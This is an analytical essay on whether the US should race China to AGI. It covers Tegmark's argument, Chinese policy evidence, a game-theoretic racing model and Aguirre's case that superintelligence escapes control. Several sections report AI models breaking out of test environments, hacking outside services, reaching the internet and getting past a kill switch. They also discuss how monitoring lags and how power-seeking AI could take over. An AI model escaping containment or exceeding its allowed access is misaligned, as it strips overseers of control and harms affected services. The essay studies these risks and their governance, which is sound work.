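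Tegmark did not answer this comment directly, but he addressed its point in replies to two others. A reader named Nicholas wanted an alternative that would satisfy American nationalists as well as people worried about safety. Another, Akash, asked what the United States should do if compelling evidence showed that China was determined to build AGI as quickly as possible. Tegmark told them both that restraint did not depend on an agreement. Each government, he argued, would ban uncontrollable AGI at home to avoid losing power to it, and both would then have a reason to cooperate in stopping everyone else. He said they had not done so yet because a disinformation campaign like those for tobacco and asbestos had kept their leaders from understanding the payoffs.

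This is a good answer to the worry that an agreement would collapse through cheating, because nobody gains by secretly winning a suicide race. But it depends on both governments believing they are in one, and Akash had asked about a Chinese government that did not. In his reply, Tegmark does not say what the United States should do in that case.

A government might also understand the danger and race anyway. Another reader argued that some leaders would accept a chance of losing control of AGI if the alternative was their rival taking over. Such a country could have strict safety rules for consumer products while its army pursued AGI in secret. Each side would then need a way to check on the other, which would require an agreement after all.

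The table shows how this could happen. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI escapes control, in which case both countries lose 100, and a 70% chance that the winner controls it and gains 10 while the loser loses 10. On average, the United States loses 23 if it finishes first and 37 if it finishes second, but nothing if neither country finishes. An American president who is sure that China will build AGI regardless should therefore race, even though the race is terrible for everyone, while one who thinks that China would stop if America did should stop.

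But racing might increase the danger, as Tegmark's second premise implies. If a contest between the two countries raised the risk to 50%, the United States would lose 45 on average even if it finished first, compared with 37 if it let China build AGI alone at the original risk. Cutting corners on safety hardly matters if disaster is certain, but when disaster is only likely, the added risk can make racing the worse choice.

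A reader who made the general point about racing despite the risk complained that Tegmark had made no progress on how likely AGI is to take over, or on how likely China is to pursue it if America does not. The first complaint is unfair, since Tegmark gives many reasons to expect a takeover, though no probability. The second is fair, because his claim that an American race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one does not show that American restraint would produce Chinese restraint.

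Tegmark's warnings might encourage some people to race. One reader described a developer who believes that a laboratory can safely contain AGI for study. Such a developer would want AGI as soon as possible, to find out how dangerous it was and what to do if an enemy had it. More frightening warnings would lead this developer to spend more money on getting AGI first, unless someone also showed that it could escape from the laboratory.

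### Loss of control or lasting dictatorship

A commenter called Noosphere89 raised what may be the most important disagreement between Tegmark and the advocates of a race. People who want democracies to build AGI first may fear a permanent dictatorship more than a machine takeover. Noosphere89 guessed that Amodei would put the chance of disaster from AI at 5–25%, and of lasting authoritarian rule at 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Whether or not Amodei holds these views, someone who did could take the danger of AGI seriously and still want to hurry.

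Tegmark replied that even if dictatorship were the much more likely disaster, it would be crazy to build AGI while nobody had a convincing plan for controlling it. He argued that the same would be true for China. Both countries would instead develop powerful AI that they could control, and the threat of nuclear retaliation would continue to deter each from trying to conquer the other.

Another reader suggested that the two sides might disagree only about whether people can control AGI, and not about how likely a lasting dictatorship is if they can. A human dictator can use AGI to rule forever only if people can control it. The chance of such a dictatorship is therefore the chance that people keep control, multiplied by the chance of lasting dictatorship if they do. If both sides put the second figure at 60%, someone who is 90% sure that people will keep control gets a 54% chance of dictatorship,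 while someone who gives control a 10% chance gets 6%.

This also shows a weakness in Tegmark's reply. A would-be dictator has nothing to gain from AGI if it is almost certain to escape control, but the lack of a convincing plan to control it does not make escape almost certain. If the Chinese government had even a one-in-three chance of controlling AGI, other countries would have good reason to fear that it would try. Other readers pointed out that dictatorship is a danger in the United States too. They doubted that the country would remain a democracy for long if its president commanded a superhuman AI.

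### The challenge to produce a plan

Several readers answered Tegmark's challenge with plans. Noosphere89 proposed training AI on large artificial datasets illustrating human values, before the system became clever enough to fool the people judging it. Another reader suggested making an AI agent stop before any important action, predict the consequences and compare them with a written set of ethical rules. A third pointed to plans that researchers had already published.

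Tegmark thanked Noosphere89 but objected that the plan had "no theorems or proofs, or even quantitative risk bounds" (upper limits on the chance of failure). He had originally asked only for "an actual plan", which is a lower standard. Noosphere89 answered that nobody knows how to prove that an AI will never do harm in the outside world, and that several imperfect safeguards together might be enough. The reader who had proposed the ethical checks added that no industry proves its products safe, and that engineers rely on evidence, calculations and argument instead.

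Noosphere89 and the other reader are probably right about proofs. Airlines trust jet engines because of tests and decades of experience, not because anyone has proved that an engine will not fail. But this reliance on experience is a problem for anyone who wants to launch AGI soon. Engineers learned from engines that failed, and if Tegmark is right about the danger, people may not get to learn from an AGI that escapes. The other reader agreed with Tegmark on this much, and wrote that a sane world would prohibit anything like a self-teaching AGI until researchers had carefully tested these methods in closed environments.

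### How the institute has restated the argument

The institute's central claim has changed little since 2024, but the institute has presented it to different audiences. In 2025, its *Recommendations for AI Action Plan* advised the Trump administration to impose a moratorium on AI that might escape human control. It put this recommendation under the heading of protecting the presidency from "power loss", which adapts the argument from national self-interest to appeal to the president.

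On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama, signed it, along with more than 50,000 others, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Asking developers to wait for a consensus on safety strengthened the institute's argument, because the survey shows that such a consensus is far away, while it does not support Tegmark's 2024 claim of a consensus that AGI was dangerous.

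In June 2026, Anthropic urged companies to consider slowing down or pausing because of the risks of AI that improves itself. Less than two years earlier, Tegmark had accused Anthropic's leader of promoting a suicide race. The Future of Life Institute responded with a *Statement* (2026) in which Anthony Aguirre, by then the institute's president and chief executive, warned of a "runaway to superintelligence" but said that the companies' change of mind should give everyone hope.

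By September the institute was appealing to governments collectively, which brought it closer to the reader who had said the winning move was agreement. Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that at the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and Trump said the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control it. Two days later, Aguirre (2026), in another *Statement*, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation was urgent and required practical solutions. On 28 September, after heads of state had jointly called for control of the most advanced models, the institute's director of policy, Mark Brakel, proposed as one such solution an immediate limit on recursive self-improvement, according to the institute's *Media room*.

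## Whether China is racing to AGI

Tegmark's first premise is that an American race would set off a Chinese one. Helberg had gone further and told Reuters that China was already racing. This could mean that Chinese companies want AGI, that the Chinese state is paying for a drive to reach it first, or that China would speed up if the United States began a crash programme. There is strong evidence that the companies want AGI, but it does little to show a state-funded drive. Tegmark's premise is about how China would respond to a crash programme, and there is hardly any direct evidence on that.

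### What the companies want

Several heads of Chinese AI companies say openly that they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, says, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Both remarks appear in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an imaginary debate from April 2025 between someone who believes China is racing to AGI and a sceptic. The sceptic cites Robin Li, the head of Baidu, who thinks that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there.

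Alibaba has a more detailed plan and far more money than the start-ups. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described three phases on the way to superintelligence: general intelligence, then systems that act on their own, and finally systems that improve themselves. TechNode (2025) reported that Alibaba's cloud business planned for its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. That February, Alibaba had promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous decade, according to Fortune (2025). By September, the company was planning to invest more than that (Alibaba, 2025).

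Some of this is salesmanship, since Alibaba sells cloud computing and Wu predicts that only five or six cloud platforms will dominate the world market. The company did not say in February how it would divide the money, and much of it could go to ordinary business services. But Wu has a believable commercial reason to want AGI. He says that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so machines that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry.

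Chinese companies may want AGI as much as American ones do, but they are spending far less on it. Alibaba's original plan comes to about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings, an American think tank. On average, each would spend about nine times as much as Alibaba. The start-ups are further behind. Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

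They may also have a different kind of AGI in mind. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, explains in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that many Chinese researchers believe AGI will need a body. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, describes building a "brain" that understands language and images, giving it hands and feet, letting it act in the world, and using the results to retrain it. This would be slower than having software rewrite itself, since a robot takes as long to drop a cup as a person does. Qian suspects the theory is popular partly because it suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips.

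Chinese companies are nevertheless doing much of what American companies do. MiniMax, known in China as a purely commercial company, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither called this recursive self-improvement, though Qian thinks most technical readers would. Others have since become more open about it. In November 2026, jacquesthibs reported in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs also had the impression that Chinese companies are now "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Wu, at least in public, believes in both AGI and superintelligence.

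### What the state wants

The Chinese government could be funding a race regardless of what these companies say, and the companies could be racing without its help. Most specialists share the view in Kyle Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) makes the main argument against this view.

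Part of the disagreement is about how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI. It can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that can both translate and write code. China's top leaders first used the term in the spring of 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT. An article in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, then explained that it referred to systems that could do several kinds of task. The industry ministry grouped AGI with the metaverse and made it a priority for funding, but the projects it described included data centres with only 1,024 chips, when American companies were moving towards clusters of 100,000.

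The two sides disagree about whether the AI Plus plan, which China's cabinet issued in August 2025, aims at AGI. The Jamestown Foundation says the plan wrote AGI-linked targets into national policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The passages that the Jamestown Foundation quotes are about "intelligent agents", AI models for science and companies built around AI, all of which a government could want for economic growth. The Jamestown Foundation also finds AGI ambitions in a 2018 speech by Xi Jinping, though it concedes that he did not use the term. By this standard, almost any ambitious technology policy would count as an AGI programme.

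The current five-year plan, from March 2026, is harder for sceptics to dismiss. It tells officials to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in Qian's translation. The next sentence covers "general-purpose large models" separately, so Qian argues that AGI can no longer mean just a versatile chatbot. But "explore" is a weak verb for a national priority, and AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary. The plan mentions AI 52 times, five times as often as its predecessor, according to VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*. Most of the government's aims for AI are practical, such as spreading it across 90% of the economy by 2030.

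There are good domestic reasons for this emphasis. China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, and its population over 60 is nearly as large as the entire US population. Robots that can work in factories and care homes would soon help China cope with these changes, whether or not anyone builds AGI. Senior officials presenting the country's industrial plans for 2026–2030 in August talked about AI standards, factory robots and self-driving cars, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026).

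The Jamestown Foundation's claims about research institutes and local programmes are better supported. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with the core mental abilities of a person. The city published measures in 2023 to pool computing power and look for "new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai started its own programme in 2025. Hannas, Chang and Chou, at Georgetown University, also found that China's leading state-funded institutes were pursuing AGI by letting AI learn in real environments, with the city of Wuhan as a test bed. The state is therefore paying for some research that openly aims at AGI. But much of that research takes a different approach from OpenAI's, and the director of the Beijing institute doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI.

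A crash programme would also need a lot of money and chips in one place, since chips are not much use for training a frontier model if they cannot work on the same job. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years for the whole AI industry, including robots, drones, new materials and the use of AI in biological manufacturing. ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them over many small data centres that often stood partly idle. Transformer reports that the government has still made no concerted effort to bring them together.

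ChinaTalk concluded that the sceptic had the better case. That still seems right at the end of 2026, though by a smaller margin. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". After the release of Kimi K3, a writer in The Wire China said it was a mistake to conclude from the government's interest in economic growth that China was not serious about AGI. K3 is good evidence of Moonshot's abilities, but it does not show that the government ordered the company to beat America to AGI.

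The Party may be starting to take superintelligence more seriously. In mid-November 2026 its theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with people's and threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article gives some support to Tegmark's belief that the Party would not want to hand power to a machine. But a government that thinks an intelligence explosion is possible also has more reason to want one under its own control.

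### Who promotes the idea of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, concludes in his book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). He compares what Americans say about China with what China says and does. He and Kristy Loke made a similar comparison in The Wire China in September 2025, using Party documents, economic reforms and the views of policy advisers. They found that most of China's influential advisers did not expect AGI soon, and that there was no sign of a Manhattan-type project. They wrote that the real race to AGI was between American companies.

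In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues followed this with *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on how technology companies have used the story. They trace its use and the policies that companies were asking for at the time. The article in Transformer, by one of the paper's authors, draws on this research and gives many examples from advertisements, congressional hearings and submissions to the government:

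- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later decided that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese companies. He was testifying after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data.
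- In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for their website.
- In its advice on Trump's AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Altman claimed that China had an AGI Manhattan Project seven years before the commission proposed an American one, and nobody has since found the Chinese project.

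These examples show convincingly that companies find the race useful, but the claim that there is one could still be true. Tracing who repeats the claim is a poor way to find out who started it, because anyone who looks for self-interested companies in Washington will find them. By Transformer's own account, American fears of losing a race date from 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI. Politicians also use the story without being paid to. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that at a Senate hearing that year, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell agreed that "we want to win".

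American companies disagree about what winning the race would mean. Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips so that democracies build powerful AI first. Nvidia wants to sell chips abroad, and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, while he was Trump's adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of Chinese. Chinese and American companies certainly compete for customers, and it is easy to mistake that for evidence that they are racing to AGI, which is doubtful.

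### Whether an American race would provoke a Chinese one

If the Chinese state is not yet racing, the commission was wrong about the facts, but Tegmark's premise could still be right. It would also matter more, because an American crash programme might start a race that would not otherwise happen. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative of a race becomes widely accepted.

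China has reacted to American limits on its chip supply, which the Biden administration tightened sharply in October 2022. A state investment fund has since raised $47 billion for Chinese chipmaking. China has also put export controls on half of the 20 minerals that VandeHei lists as essential for AI and related technology. In 2025 it summoned Nvidia over alleged security problems in the company's chips, which Nvidia denied. UTS (2025), an Australian university, published a prediction that China would then push harder for self-sufficiency. The consultancy Rhodium Group describes a "snowball effect", in which each American restriction leads China to look for new ways to pressure the United States.

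Some of this would have happened anyway. China set up its first big chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, and its ambitions in high technology go back decades, as DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out. Phenomenal World (2025) says the controls may well have encouraged innovation in China as much as they held it back. A country that loses access to foreign chips will try to make its own even if it only wants them for phones and cars. China's reaction to the controls shows that it responds when America tries to hold it back, but not how it would respond if America developed AI faster.

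Trump's AI plan of July 2025 is a slightly better test. The plan, titled *Winning the Race*, opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. That month, China's premier, Li Qiang, announced a plan for AI governance at a conference in Shanghai and called for "global solidarity". China released AI Plus in August, apparently without mentioning AGI. In November Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, and four months later China still promised only to "explore" AGI in its five-year plan. China doesn't seem to have started racing to AGI during this period.

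Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, was in Shanghai when the American plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that American talk of a race could weaken restraint in China without producing a new programme visible to outsiders.

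Even *Winning the Race* aimed mainly to remove regulations and spread American technology around the world, rather than to build AGI through a crash programme, and some of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. The administration later allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China, which would be odd if it were racing China to AGI. China has therefore never had to respond to the kind of project the commission proposed.

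American successes seem to have influenced Beijing more than American speeches. China's leaders began to talk about AGI only after ChatGPT came out. Stalin likewise had only a small atomic bomb project during the war, and turned it into a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. An American AGI project that was visibly succeeding would probably provoke China to race, and a well-funded one might do so even before it succeeded. Tegmark's "virtually guarantees" is still too strong, since China could instead copy the result or concentrate on robots.

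American restraint may not bring the Chinese restraint he hopes for, because Wu and Liang would still have commercial and scientific reasons to want AGI if OpenAI stopped. The Chinese government would have to stop them. It has been willing to slow companies down, as when it made Baidu wait months for permission to offer its chatbot to the public. But that requirement applied to what Baidu could release, and a ban on building AGI would also have to cover what companies train in private.

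### If China changed its mind

A defender of the commission could accept all this and still want to prepare. Intentions can change quickly, while data centres and power stations take years to build, so military planners usually focus more on what a rival could do than on what it says it wants. VandeHei cites an estimate that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. Chinese companies are only months behind their American rivals and are already automating their own research. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst whom Qian quotes, worries that if China comes to believe in AGI late, it will have to pay more to catch up, with dangerous results.

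The argument is a good reason to prepare, but not for any particular kind of preparation. The United States could protect its models from theft, watch Chinese data centres and study how to control AGI without hurrying to build it. A Chinese planner who applied the same reasoning, ignoring American intentions and looking only at American capabilities, would see the best models in the world and $650 billion of spending, and would already have started a crash programme. If both governments planned this way, they could end up in a race that neither wanted.

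How much the United States can afford to wait depends on whether it would notice a Chinese race in time. ChinaTalk suggested looking for a radical concentration of resources together with a change of tone in public statements. Several more specific signs would be worth watching for:

- The state gathers chips from many owners into a few enormous clusters and gives them to one developer or a small group. There is no public evidence of this.
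- A national plan gives AGI a deadline, a budget and an agency in charge. The current plan gives it none of these.
- The government stops companies from publishing their best models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) repeats a report that officials have discussed limits on foreign downloads with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Chinese lab leaders said they had felt no pressure to close their models, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).
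- Leading researchers stop publishing and travelling. China has already told the heads of its AI companies to avoid visiting the United States, according to a Reuters report that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites.

The last two signs are ambiguous, because a government might do both simply to protect trade secrets. Official language is not very reliable either. Qian warns that Chinese laboratories can build self-improving systems without using the words that American analysts listen for. The chips are probably the best sign to watch, since a cluster of 100,000 needs as much electricity as a city and is hard to hide. Analysts would still have to find out who was paying for it, because Alibaba might build one just to rent it out.

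## Whether the winner would control what it built

Whether or not China is racing, Tegmark expects the winner to lose control of what it built, for two reasons. Teams that fear losing may rush and build something dangerous that a slower team could have made safe. The system might also be impossible to control, however carefully its makers worked. A country with a comfortable lead could avoid the first problem by slowing down, but that would not help if no amount of care was enough.

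### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) expressed the worry about haste as a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

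Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is roughly the view of an American official who sees no difference between a Chinese AGI and a catastrophe.

In an example with two teams and an enmity of 1, neither team knows its own skill or the other's, and any value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If both choose total safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and any win goes well, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54.

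The other team can make the same calculation, so both keep cutting safety until they reach a level of 0.5. A further cut to 0.4 would then lower a team's payoff from 0.25 to about 0.24, so neither has a reason to change its level. Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

Teams that know nothing about skill settle on a safety level of s = µ/(e × n), where µ is the width of the range of skill, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. If the result is more than 1, they choose total safety. At the level s, the expected gain and loss from a slight cut in safety are equal. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount d raises its chance of winning by d/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is d × s × e/µ. The extra risk d affects the team's own project only if it wins, which happens one time in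 n, so its expected loss is d/n. The two are equal when s × e/µ = 1/n, which gives the formula for s.

The table shows results from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams and for five, with enmity set to 1. When the range of skill is wider, cutting corners has less effect on who wins.

| Teams | Range of skill | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
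|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 0 to 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five | 0 to 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, extra teams make the race more dangerous because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to lose by taking risks. More surprisingly, so does information about the teams' skill, such as measurements of how many months China is behind. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When everyone's skill is public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster, while a leader who is at least 1 ahead can choose total safety.

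However, adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters enough, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled. Public information can also be safer than private information when enmity is low. With two teams, a skill range of 0 to 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own skill and 42% if both teams know each other's skill as well.

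The model partly supports the institute's case. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk in the two-team example above, so politicians who describe a Chinese lead as the end of freedom may be doing harm by raising enmity. But other results favour the institute's opponents. A long lead reduces the risk, which is close to what supporters of the entente strategy believe. Merging teams usually helps too, so a Manhattan Project that combined the American companies might be safer than the present competition between them. Under the commission's version, however, the companies would have worked under contract and stayed separate.

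The percentages follow from invented assumptions about skill and payoffs, so they are not forecasts. One assumption is that precautions only slow a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, thought that teams would need some safety just to make their AI effective in the real world. This is true of some precautions, such as those that keep a programming assistant from deleting the wrong files. A more important assumption is that any team can have total safety if it is willing to go slower. The model is therefore relevant to the claim that racing leads teams to cut corners, but it assumes that AGI can be controlled.

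### What companies have done under pressure

The best documentary evidence that competition weakens safety comes from OpenAI's own rules. In April 2025 the company said it would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. It would also stop checking before release whether its models could manipulate people, and rely on its terms of service instead. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that, before responding to a rival in this way, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Even with these serious conditions, the clause shows that OpenAI did not mean to ignore its competitors.

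Other evidence is less direct. That spring the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers less than a week to check a major new model, less time than for earlier releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI scenario *AI 2027*, told Rodriguez that security experts at the leading companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has already infiltrated them. He said the companies skip measures that might keep spies out because these would slow them down against competitors. His account is second-hand, but if it is true, the companies' efforts to stay ahead of one another make it easier for China to catch up with all of them.

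The events of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the claim that standards keep falling. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI responded by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also begun to suspect that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the level of hacking ability defined as "critical" in its own rules.

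OpenAI reported that the new precautions brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It now monitors many more of its models' activities, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power the models use when they run. It admitted that it had not previously monitored every training run in which models used tools. Heath (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had moved resources to safety.

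On 20 September another OpenAI model got onto the live internet during training, although the company had tried to keep it offline. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It lifted the pause on 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026).

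OpenAI did all this while competition was fierce, so a company in a race can evidently stop, at least for a while. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July, and in the week of the second pause Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot".

But these pauses are only partly reassuring. Both came after something had gone wrong, both were short, and neither stopped OpenAI from selling its existing products. It is also much easier to stop when competitors are stopping too, and OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, was slowing down. Anthropic had found its own models breaking out of test environments, and it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability and paused non-essential training, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报.

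A government project might handle safety worse than a company does. OpenAI had to explain itself to customers, journalists and the owners of the systems its models had entered. A classified programme with wartime priority would answer to fewer people, and the original Manhattan Project did not pause even when its rival turned out to be far behind. The evidence from companies suggests that competition weakens safety without eliminating it and that accidents can partly restore it, a pattern that is tolerable as long as the accidents are small.

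### What it would mean to control a superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre, now the institute's president, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that care would not be enough to make building a superintelligence safe, so haste is not the whole problem. He says that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will "more and more absorb power" and give people less of it. In his view, the race would decide only "who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world".

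Aguirre defines "meaningful human control" by five requirements. In plain terms, they are:

- **Comprehensibility:** people can understand what the system is doing and why.
- **Goal modification:** they can change what it is trying to achieve.
- **Behavioural boundaries:** they can set limits that it will not cross.
- **Decision override:** they can reverse a particular decision.
- **Emergency shutdown:** they can turn it off.

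This standard is demanding, and today's models already fail the first requirement because even their makers cannot read most of what goes on inside them. In September, OpenAI's model crossed a limit, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch failed, but OpenAI still stopped the run. By November, the company said it could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Control evidently comes in degrees, and people can lose some of it and regain it.

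A weaker standard of control might be enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people do not have to approve every action if they limit what a system can access, monitor it automatically and rehearse their response to trouble. They need enough information to notice a problem, enough time to act and a workable way of stopping the system. Aguirre could accept this standard and still argue that a superintelligence would leave people without the time or the means to stop it.

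### An opponent that is faster and cleverer

Aguirre first argues that control is "inherently adversarial". People trying to control a superintelligence would be struggling against something faster and better at strategy than they were, and would lose whatever limits they had initially placed on it.

*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's book-length essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), gives his reason for treating the system as an opponent. Even a system with a harmless goal, such as reducing pollution, would have reason to gather resources and to avoid being switched off, he argues. He compares this to companies, which pursue only profit but end up seeking political influence because it helps them make money. The idea has some mathematical support. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes work by Turner and colleagues,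 who proved that in environments with certain symmetries the best strategies tend to involve gaining and keeping power. Their theorem is about ideal strategies, and a trained model may be far from ideal.

An AI that wants power also needs a realistic chance of success before an attempt to take over makes sense, as *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out. This suggests that people could control a system with bad goals by denying it opportunities. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that the immediate danger depends less on how intelligent a system is than on how much critical infrastructure it controls, and that physical keys and rules requiring several people's approval can keep it away from the most dangerous equipment.

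The same paper acknowledges that these safeguards cannot stop an AI that acts the moment it gets access to something purely digital, such as a payment system or a cloud account. OpenAI's incidents were digital. A race adds another problem, because a country that wants a decisive advantage from AGI has to connect it to laboratories, factories and perhaps weapons. An isolated AGI with no internet connection would be much safer, but it would do little to deter China.

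Aguirre's argument is more convincing for superintelligence than for AGI. A system about as able as a good engineer might seek more power but have no way to get it. He thinks the distinction will not matter for long, because AGI could improve itself into a superintelligence much faster than people expect. The paper on control and knowledge boundaries gives a reason to doubt that speed, since some research depends on physical experiments, and greater intelligence cannot make a cell culture grow in a second. Software research has fewer such delays, though it needs chips.

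Developers would also have difficulty checking whether Aguirre is right, because they cannot safely give a superintelligence a real chance of taking over. They can only test how a model behaves when it has no such chance.

### The slow chief executive

His second argument applies even if the AI's goals are good. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. During an eight-hour night, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks. Even well-meaning employees find ways to work around a boss who is rarely available. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, called the analogy "quite persuasive" in *Import AI 435*.

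Aguirre's factor of 50 for speed is also plausible. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects powerful AI to absorb information and act roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as people, with millions of copies running at once.

Many institutions control things they cannot follow in detail, but this relies on the people in charge being able to judge results in time. A parliament can give a central bank an inflation target without understanding every trade the bank makes, and shareholders who know little about engineering can dismiss the head of an aircraft company. If the bank could do a year's work in a morning, parliament would find it harder to notice a problem before the damage was done.

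AI could help people oversee a system that works faster than they do. In the September incident, OpenAI's automated monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, 北京商报 reported. That is quick by human standards, but a system that works 50 times as fast as a person could do 15 hours of human work in those 18 minutes. An AI monitor could keep up and intervene by itself, but people would then have to trust it, and control would depend on having aligned at least one very capable system.

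Aguirre goes further and says that even perfect alignment would not give people meaningful control. He may be right, but then losing control is less likely to mean ruin. A perfectly aligned superintelligence would do what its makers, or humanity, wanted, and it might run things well. Aguirre writes in his chapter on AGI that a world of powerful, uncontrolled AI "might end up being a good world" for people, though he adds that it would no longer be theirs.

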